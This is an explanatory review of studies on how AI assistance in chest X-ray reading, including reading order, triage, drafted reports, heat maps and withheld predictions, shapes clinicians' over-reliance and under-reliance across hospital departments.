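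In some combinations, radiologists using AI asked for a senior colleague's review less often. That saves time, but if radiologists become more confident without becoming more accurate, it also removes a check on errors the AI introduces.

### Second reader

A doctor who reads the X-ray before seeing the AI result has to search the whole image without help, which should reduce errors of omission. But a doctor who has already decided may dismiss correct advice.

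Early research on chest X-rays often used AI as a second reader. Ridley's *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays* described a 2019 study in which 15 physicians performed better with an algorithm as their second reader. This design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking at the image twice. Health Imaging's *Detection system helps radiologists quickly, more accurately spot major findings* described a study that avoided this problem by randomising the order of aided and unaided readings. Readers were still faster and more accurate with AI, but the study only compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show when the AI result should appear.

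### Does an initial answer protect against over-reliance?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) directly compared concurrent reading with using AI as a second reader. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who read X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the X-ray and the AI result together. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then clicked a button to reveal the AI result and could revise their answers.

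Each participant judged whether 33 possible findings were present on each of 40 X-rays. The researchers had chosen many of these X-rays because experts disagreed about them. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and flagged those at 60% or more with a red triangle. The reference standard was the majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

| Measure | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first answer |
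|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that participants called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which participants found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

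Participants who answered first were less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. If the differences in the table were exact, showing the AI result late would lower accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raise it by four when it was wrong. Showing it late would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of findings. In this experiment, the AI was right on 94% of findings and was more accurate than either group of participants.

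These differences are small and uncertain, since there were only 19 participants and the two groups contained different people. The results for findings close to the 60% cut-off are better evidence that the order mattered. Participants who saw the AI from the start called 20% of findings present when the AI's confidence was just below the cut-off (55% to 59%), and 48% when it was just above (60% to 65%) and the flag appeared. Among those who answered before seeing the AI, the figure rose less, from 25% to 40%.

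Whether participants saw the AI result from the start or answered first made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. They marked 67% of the flagged critical findings as present when they saw the AI result from the start and 65% when they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues, who made this comparison only after seeing the main results, suggest that participants examined possible emergencies more carefully in either order.

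Participants who answered before seeing the AI result revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The group's accuracy figures imply that the AI was right, according to the reference standard, in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

Participants were more willing to add a finding than to withdraw one. Forty-seven of the revisions added something that the AI had flagged, and 18 removed something that it hadn't. Participants accepted about 10% of the flags they had initially disagreed with, but gave up only about 2% of their own findings that the AI hadn't flagged (calculated from the published percentages). As a second reader, this AI therefore did little to correct participants' own false alarms.

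Asking for an initial answer did not detectably increase the time spent on each image. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual participants' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants who answered first nevertheless felt that the AI did less to speed them up. Fogliato and colleagues think that reopening a completed decision takes effort, so participants tended to glance at the AI result and move on.

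People sometimes change their first answers more readily than these radiologists did. In the knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues, students changed about 10% of their answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong after seeing the AI result. Experts may trust their own readings more, and the veterinary radiologists had some reason to doubt the AI, since only 52% of its flags were correct under the reference standard.

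Earlier experiments with members of the public, which Fogliato and colleagues review, gave mixed results. In one, people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on it when it was wrong. In another, people who answered first made slightly better predictions overall. In a third, the order had no detectable effect. None of these people were experts doing their own work, but the veterinary experiment also lacked parts of normal practice. Its participants had no clinical history, saw a single image of each dog and knew that their answers wouldn't affect the dog's treatment.

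The evidence suggests that asking doctors for an initial answer before they see the AI result reduces over-reliance somewhat, but can increase under-reliance by as much or more. That may be worthwhile if the AI is often wrong, but it wastes good advice if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI result from the start, but asking radiologists who disagree with a confident AI result on a critical finding to write down their reasons or get a colleague's opinion. They didn't test either safeguard, and they warn that forcing people to think longer can reduce trust in the AI.

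### Triage of the worklist

Triage moves X-rays with suspected disease up the queue, so it can delay the cases that the AI misses. If the AI misses a pneumothorax on the third X-ray in the queue and flags six X-rays behind it, the missed case drops to ninth. An X-ray's position in the queue also gives the doctor a hint of the AI's result before the image opens, as a score in the worklist does.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested triage on 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners in the UK. The researchers randomly switched prioritisation on or off by day. The software also produced a second image that outlined and labelled suspicious areas, as *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* explains. AI was available whether prioritisation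 was on or off, so the trial isolates the effect of changing the reading order.

AI prioritisation of X-rays sped up reports but not lung cancer diagnoses. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 13 hours saved on the report are about 1% of a 44-day wait. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals shouldn't include worklist prioritisation when they use chest AI in this setting.

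Triage helps more where the queue causes a dangerous delay. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one hospital deployment for brain CT in which AI reduced the median time to detect bleeding from 512 minutes to 19. The closest equivalent on a chest X-ray is a large, unsuspected pneumothorax.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested whether AI could find such cases. Their program writes draft reports for X-rays at a US health system with 12 hospitals. For nearly three months in 2024, a second program searched the drafts for signs of a pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It excluded patients in whom doctors would already expect one, such as those who had just had chest surgery. Clinicians received no alerts during the test.

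The system screened 97,651 X-rays of all parts of the body and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. It found 24 of the 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria and had led a radiologist to call the clinical team. In eight of the nine cases it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists' calls came after a median of 24.5 minutes.

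A few patients waited much longer. An emergency department sent one patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later when a senior radiologist saw it. An alert might have prevented this, but a silent test can't show whether the emergency doctor would have believed it, or how doctors would react to alerts over time when more than a quarter were false.

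### Reports drafted by AI

When AI drafts the report before the doctor opens the X-ray, the doctor edits and signs a report instead of writing one. This makes findings the AI missed harder to notice. If software only marks abnormalities and misses a pneumothorax, the doctor still has to describe the unmarked area. A draft may already include the sentence "no pneumothorax", which the doctor can approve without having looked.

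Huang and colleagues studied AI-drafted reports in live care between November 2023 and April 2024. Their program used the current X-ray, one earlier examination and brief clinical details, and adapted to the radiologist who would sign the report. The draft was usually ready within seconds, and radiologists could load it through a template in their normal reporting software. They used the program for 11,980 examinations, 82% of them chest X-rays. The researchers compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the program.

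The average time to complete a report fell by 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. The range of plausible savings was wide, from about 8 to 51 seconds. Times didn't change among similar radiologists who had no access to the drafts, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely explanation. But Huang and colleagues didn't randomise the examinations. Radiologists chose when to load a draft and may have done so more often for simple cases.

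Report quality appeared unchanged. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half from before the drafts were introduced and half from after, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Later corrections were about as rare in both periods, with 16 before and 17 after. These are weak tests for over-reliance, because a correction appears only when somebody notices the mistake, and a few hundred reviews can easily miss a rare but dangerous error.

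The amount of editing doesn't show how much radiologists relied on the draft either. In half of the chest reports, they made at least 31 word changes for every 100 words of the draft. Some of those edits may have corrected a diagnosis, and others may have changed only the style. Nobody recorded what the radiologists would have concluded without the draft, so we can't tell from the study whether they relied on it or independently agreed with it.

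Other studies have found time savings. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists saved an average of 14 seconds per image on 758 X-rays. They read the images first without AI and edited AI drafts in a second session, so practice may explain part of the gain. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* adds that one radiologist, who was sceptical of the drafts throughout, became slower. Checking a draft one doesn't trust can take longer than writing a report from scratch.

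In another study led by Hong, with a different program, AI-drafted reports cut reading time by about a quarter and radiologists accepted them more as the trial went on, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*. The radiologists may have learned when the program was reliable, or they may have started to check less. In clinical use with 296 patients, Janus-Pro-CXR reduced interpretation time by 18.3% and improved the reports' quality scores, according to *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*.

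### Where readers look when AI fills in the report

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at University Hospital Aachen in Germany that recorded where eight readers looked and what they wrote. The four novices, two medical students and two trainee radiologists, had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays. The other four were more advanced trainees who had reported an average of about 4,500.

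Each reader reported the same 35 bedside X-rays from intensive care in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first session they typed free text. In the second they filled in a template that listed findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, with a menu for severity. In the third, the AI had already filled in the template and the readers could change its entries. The researchers used kappa to measure the readers' agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists.

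| Readers | Measure | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Novices | Reporting time, seconds | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Novices | Gaze resting on X-ray, seconds | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Novices | Gaze resting on report, seconds | 13.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| More experienced | Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
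| More experienced | Reporting time, seconds | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| More experienced | Gaze resting on X-ray, seconds | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| More experienced | Gaze resting on report, seconds | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Most of the time saving came from the empty template, which cut the average time per X-ray across all eight readers from 88 seconds to 37. The AI's entries saved another 12 seconds. The empty template made almost no difference to accuracy, measured as agreement with the experts, but the AI's entries brought novices up to the level of the more experienced readers.

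Khoobi and colleagues emphasise that the templates shifted novices' attention from the report towards the X-ray. The share of gaze time that novices spent on the X-ray rose from 68% with free text to 74% with the empty template, but the AI's entries didn't raise it any further. When the template contained those entries, novices spent less time looking at both the report and the X-ray, and looked at the X-ray for about half as long as with the empty template. That could reflect efficient checking or the beginning of over-reliance. With so few readers, the difference in gaze between the two templates wasn't statistically significant.

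Other results point to under-reliance. The AI alone had a kappa of 0.81, so the readers' changes to its entries, on balance, reduced agreement with the experts. The researchers had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress and might make mistakes, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. Readers might make fewer changes, both good and bad, in a hospital that presented the same software as a proven product.

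All readers completed the sessions in the same order, so some of the added speed may come from practice. Memory of the images is less likely to explain the gain in accuracy, because accuracy improved only once the AI was introduced. The template may also have made the task artificially easy. It had no field for pneumothorax, and readers who used it looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. Whether or not an AI fills it in, a template that directs attention to the listed findings can speed up reading but lead readers to look less at the rest of the image.

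### Reports without a doctor

Some products report clearly normal X-rays themselves, so no doctor reads them. This is complete reliance, because the hospital accepts the AI's answer in advance. Doctors can't be swayed by a false mark or stick to a wrong first answer on these images, but they also can't catch anything the AI missed.

When software clears X-rays without a doctor reading them, safety depends largely on the cut-off below which it classifies an X-ray as normal. In a hypothetical example, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 show disease. A cautious cut-off might clear 200 X-rays, including one with disease, while a looser one might clear 450, including nine with disease. If the software were used only for triage, a doctor would still read those nine later. If no doctor reads them, the mistakes may stay hidden until the patients become more ill. Even the cautious cut-off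 would also raise the share of diseased X-rays on the doctors' list from 40% to about 50%.

The case for such products rests on AI being better at recognising normal X-rays than at diagnosing abnormal ones. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) reports that four commercial tools missed about as many findings as 72 radiologists on 2,040 X-rays but raised more false alarms. Imaging Technology News' *Radiologists outperformed AI identifying lung diseases chest x ray* quotes Plesner, who led the study, as saying that AI could identify normal X-rays effectively but shouldn't make diagnoses autonomously. False alarms do little harm in a product that only clears normal X-rays, because each one sends the image to a doctor.

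Missed disease matters far more, and products differ widely in how much they miss. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of software from seven manufacturers, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Those figures are for detecting cancer, and a manufacturer can set a much more cautious cut-off for clearing normal X-rays. Even so, a hospital can't take one product's good performance as evidence that another is safe to use without a doctor.

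## How heat maps, scores and withheld predictions affect reliance

What an AI program displays limits how well a doctor can check its result. When analyzing an X-ray for pneumonia, a program can mark a region of the image, give a probability, show a similar X-ray from a past patient, or withhold its prediction and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

### What each display leaves unchecked

A region mark, such as a box, an arrow or a heat map, shows the doctor where to look. It doesn't explain why the program labelled the area as pneumonia rather than another disease, and it gives no information about the unmarked parts of the lung. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging on a different kind of scan, similarly found that region marks helped radiologists verify individual spots, but not the reasoning that led from the spots to a cancer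 stage.

A heat map may also highlight the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two programs on X-rays from one US hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and checked their heat maps on X-rays from another, Stanford. For 520 findings, they checked whether the hottest point of the heat map lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of findings with one program and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the outlined area 88.8% of the time.

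A probability score gives the program's estimate of how likely disease is, but not where the disease is or why the program gave that score, and the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. One of the two programs ranked Stanford patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) well above those without it. But the cut-off that the researchers had set on NIH images caught 42.4% of cases at the NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford, so a doctor who relied on it at Stanford would have missed almost every case.

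A comparison image shows a typical example of the disease that the program suggests. The doctor can compare it with the patient's X-ray but still has to find the abnormality, and a close resemblance to pneumonia doesn't rule out other diseases that look like it.

Withholding a doubtful prediction keeps it from the doctor, who shouldn't treat its absence as evidence for or against disease. The system has to identify which predictions to withhold, and errors it makes with high confidence will still reach the doctor.

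### Arrows on correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether marking the image helps when the advice is right. Online, 117 internal medicine or emergency physicians and 106 radiologists in the US and Canada each reviewed eight chest X-rays, which came with a short history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. A radiologist on the research team had prepared the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human colleague. On half of the cases, arrows pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. The analysis excluded two X-rays, one because it was normal and had nothing to point at, and the other because a technical fault had removed its arrows.

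The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They had little room to improve because they accepted most of the correct diagnoses even without arrows. In the group that believed the advice came from an AI, radiologists reached 94.6% with arrows and the other physicians 86.8%. The arrows appeared to help radiologists considerably on the hardest X-ray, which supports this explanation. Gaube and colleagues suggest that written findings may be enough to direct radiologists to the right spot, while other physicians benefit more from an arrow.

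All the advice was correct, so the researchers scored an answer as accurate whenever it matched the advice. The 5.7-point gain may therefore come from better checking or from greater deference. Gaube and colleagues suspected that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in their 2021 experiment with the same X-rays often did.

### Boxes and comparison images

Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University led an experiment in which 220 US physicians, mostly trainees, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was right on six X-rays and wrong on two. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarises the results. Of the participants, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. They opened each X-ray before seeing the suggested diagnosis, which they could accept, edit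 or reject. It came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either boxes around the suspicious areas or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease.

| AI advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Comparison image | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
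| Wrong | Comparison image | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, participants who saw boxes were significantly more accurate than those who saw comparison images. The largest gains were on an X-ray with a rib fracture, where accuracy rose from 46% to 64%, and one with a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), where it rose from 80% to 97%. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two displays could easily be due to chance, but only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the measured differences for right and wrong advice were exact, boxes would produce more correct diagnoses than comparison images unless the AI was wrong on more than three-quarters of cases.

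The advice itself mattered far more than how it was explained. About 97% of participants correctly diagnosed a pneumothorax on one X-ray when the AI did, but only 26% did when the AI suggested pneumonia. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap. But nobody read the X-ray without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from right advice helping participants rather than wrong advice misleading them.

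The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for how quickly participants agreed with the AI. Radiologists and other physicians both agreed faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. With boxes, they seem to have spent less time checking and caught no more of the errors, which suggests that the boxes did more than make checking easier.

When the advice was correct, boxes improved non-radiologists' accuracy only when the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists' accuracy only when it was lower. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes easily swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence comparison images. However, high-confidence advice also had tighter boxes and comparison images more typical of the disease. The confidence figures were random, so they didn't indicate whether the advice was right.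 Radiologists were better than other physicians at telling correct from incorrect advice. On a usefulness scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.2 points higher than incorrect advice, compared with 0.4 points for the others.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

Supporters of explanations argue that doctors can check advice better when they can see what it is based on. If so, explanations should make doctors accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. Critics argue that an explanation makes any advice more convincing, in which case doctors will accept more of both.

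In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), the results for radiologists mostly fit the second pattern. In the experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had them. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the AI's score alone or the score with a heat map. Radiologists with the heat map followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those with the score alone. But they overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7%.

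The heat map still helped overall, because the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. Radiologists with the heat map averaged 4.4 more correct readings where the AI was right and 0.3 fewer where it was wrong, which raised the total from about 35.5 to 39.5 (calculated from the published rates). The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. In a parallel experiment, factory workers who inspected circuit boards did catch more AI errors with heat maps, overruling 96.9% of wrong predictions compared with 86.4% without. A missing component is probably easier to verify than a faint shadow on a lung, which may explain the difference.

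Written explanations can be more persuasive than heat maps. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were mostly not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a sentence or two of explanation, or with both. The AI's suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Three radiologists had decided whether each suggestion was right and separately rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

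Accuracy across all the X-rays didn't differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They nevertheless preferred the text and ranked the heat map last, below no explanation. They believed the AI was less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate.

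Kayser and colleagues found that explanations helped when their quality matched that of the AI's advice. A poor explanation of a wrong diagnosis could alert the reader to the error. But a text may also correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the left lung and attribute it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its text was mostly accurate, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. When the explanation's quality did match that of the advice, showing the heat map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over no explanation.

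Heat maps can expose errors only if they look worse when the AI is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at large scale, without clinicians, by measuring how strongly each heat map was concentrated on the chest rather than the background. At the NIH and Stanford, this measure barely distinguished correct flags from incorrect ones. At the Vietnamese hospitals, it worked moderately well for one program (an AUC of 0.62), but the program's own confidence score worked better (0.69). A doctor may notice subtler problems that this measure doesn't capture, such as heat on a normal blood vessel. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a plausible heat map means a correct diagnosis.

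The strongest recent evidence that explanations help comes from an experiment with a language model. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed cases from text and images, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Accuracy was highest with the step-by-step argument, 7.2 percentage points above the single diagnosis and 9.7 above the list. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, attributes this to the argument helping doctors compare the recommendation with what they knew. That is plausible, but accuracy would also rise if the argument persuaded doctors to accept more of the advice and most of it was right. The cases covered radiology in general, so the gain may differ for chest X-rays.

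Doctors' opinions don't settle whether AI explanations help. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, and four of them found that explanations increased trust. But more trust is an improvement only if doctors had trusted the AI too little. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box with a written report as the best explanation. Yet across all the types of explanation tested, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses. An earlier randomised study of clinicians found that explanations didn't offset the harm from a systematically biased AI.

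On balance, the explanations now in use reduce under-reliance more reliably than they reduce over-reliance. Heat maps and boxes can raise accuracy when the AI is usually right, as they did for the radiologists looking for lung lesions. The evidence that they protect against the AI's errors is much weaker.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If a program's confidence is a better guide to its errors than its heat maps, one option is selective prediction, which hides the predictions the program is least sure of. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 56.6% of one program's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half would have removed many of these errors, but 42.1% of the remaining flags would still have been false. Keeping the half with heat most concentrated on the chest would have left 50.3% false.

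Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that doctors who receive no prediction decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real records of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, examination findings and laboratory results. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

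Each clinician worked through nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong score. The second group first had to confirm that a missing score did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

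The researchers, not the AI, chose which predictions to withhold. They knew the correct diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real system would have to rely on something like its own confidence, so it would withhold fewer wrong predictions and more correct ones. The table covers only the predictions that the researchers withheld from one group and showed to the other, and the corresponding decisions made without AI.

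| Measure | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the disease left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the disease treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate, and withholding them recovered some of the lost accuracy. Unnecessary treatment returned almost to its level without AI, but missed treatment remained about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions.

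This difference makes sense if clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. Hiding a wrongly high score would remove a reason for unnecessary treatment, but hiding a wrongly low score might still leave clinicians less likely to give necessary treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also suggest that, because clinicians could still see scores for the other diseases, those diseases may have come to mind more easily than the one without a score. The experiment didn't test either explanation. The researchers also point out that leaving respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily, so withholding predictions in this setting may fail to prevent the more serious error.

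Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had never used one in their work, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI, compared with two points higher among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause. The survey's fixed order is another weakness, because fatigue could have affected the later cases, which all involved AI.

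### Abstention and perceived expertise

Withholding AI advice on some cases can also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 online participants who made personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. None of the tasks involved medicine. For each of eight decisions, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and then decided whether to change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help, and received none on two of the first six decisions.

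Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice switched to its recommendation, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI had always given advice. Among the other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the confident participants' result to mental effort, arguing that people who are confident in their own judgment find it tiring to keep weighing it against the AI's, and that less frequent advice spares them some of that work.

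If radiologists react in the same way, an AI that sometimes withholds its prediction could reduce under-reliance like that of the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, who rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI result. But Wolczynski and colleagues withheld predictions at random and made sure that all the advice they showed was sound, so accepting more of it carried little risk. Radiologists who accepted more advice from a real AI would also accept more of the errors it makes with high confidence.

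## Differences between hospital departments

Several clinicians in a hospital may see the same AI result. A radiologist sees it while working through a long list of X-rays, an emergency doctor while treating a breathless patient, and a junior doctor on a ward perhaps hours before any report arrives. They differ in how well they read X-rays and in what else they know about the patient, so the same mark may persuade one and not another.

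### Conditions in each department

The table gives typical conditions, which vary between hospitals.

| Department | Training in reading chest X-rays | Access to the patient | Time to decide | Usual image | Radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Years of specialist training | Usually none, only notes and earlier scans | Short for each image, with a long queue | All kinds | Radiologists write it |
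| Emergency | Varies widely | Can question and examine the patient | Minutes if the patient is unstable | Standing or lying | Often not ready |
| Intensive care | Frequent practice, less formal training | Constant, but many patients are sedated | Minutes if the patient deteriorates | Lying down, with tubes and wires | May be delayed |
| Wards | Often junior doctors | Daily, with full notes | Usually hours | Mixed | Often not ready at first |
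| Outpatient clinics | Depends on the specialty | During the appointment | Usually days | Standing, good quality | Often ready by the appointment |

Training should help a doctor reject bad advice, such as a mark on a skin fold.

Doctors who examine the patient have evidence that the AI lacks. A radiologist and the AI both assess the same image, so a radiologist who treats an AI mark as separate evidence may count the same information twice. This should be a smaller problem for an emergency doctor who hears no breath sounds on one side of the chest, because that finding overlaps less with the AI mark. Examining the patient is less of an advantage in intensive care. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a study of pneumothorax detection in patients with COVID-19, reports that a pneumothorax may not be obvious on examination when a patient is on a ventilator, and that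 the radiologist is often the first to notice it.

When no radiologist is available, the AI may be the only second opinion. *Interpreting a chest X-ray*, a guide for junior doctors, warns that they may have to identify serious abnormalities alone because reports often come later. The Munich radiologist Jan Rudolph told Carey (2023), in *AI assist for x-ray reads serves nonradiologists well in the ED*, that duty doctors from internal medicine or surgery read the images in smaller German hospitals. A doctor in that position may rely on the AI more heavily. A doctor who expects a report in the morning may also follow the AI without much checking, believing that somebody will catch any mistake.

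Clinic staff usually have time to wait for the radiology report, which matters because it often conflicts with the AI analysis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that the two disagreed on 30.3% of images in the LungIMPACT trial of X-rays requested by general practitioners. Expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those disagreements.

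### The same advice given to radiologists and other physicians

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave the same advice to doctors from different departments. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians (80 from internal medicine and 47 from emergency medicine) at hospitals in the US and Canada. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays online, each with a short clinical history and advice consisting of written findings and a main diagnosis. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose two X-rays to carry inaccurate advice, with plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis. The advice on the other six was accurate.

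Human experts had written all the advice. One of the things the experiment varied was the advice's stated source. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions said that both performed on a par with experts. Participants rated the advice on a seven-point scale for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. They then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or rejected it and gave another.

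Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they followed it just as much. The label made no significant difference to the other physicians' ratings or to either group's diagnostic accuracy. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' dislike may have been too weak to affect their decisions, or that the ratings reflected what participants thought they ought to say. Doctors in a department where people speak sceptically about AI may therefore still follow its advice as often as doctors elsewhere.

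The quality of the advice had a much larger effect than its label. The first two rows of this table are calculated from the published results.

| Response to advice | Radiologists | Internal medicine and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice accepted | about 90% | about 75% |
| Inaccurate advice accepted | about 50% | about 62% |
| Participants who rejected both inaccurate suggestions | 28.3% | 17.3% |
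| Participants who rejected one of the two | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Participants who accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Inaccurate advice misled 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians every time they received it. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, but a simple test on the published counts suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all eight X-rays, the other physicians accepted about 72% of the advice, compared with about 80% for radiologists. They accepted more of the inaccurate advice and less of the accurate advice, so they showed both more over-reliance and more under-reliance. Radiologists were better at telling accurate from inaccurate advice, in their ratings as well as their decisions. They rated inaccurate advice a full point lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

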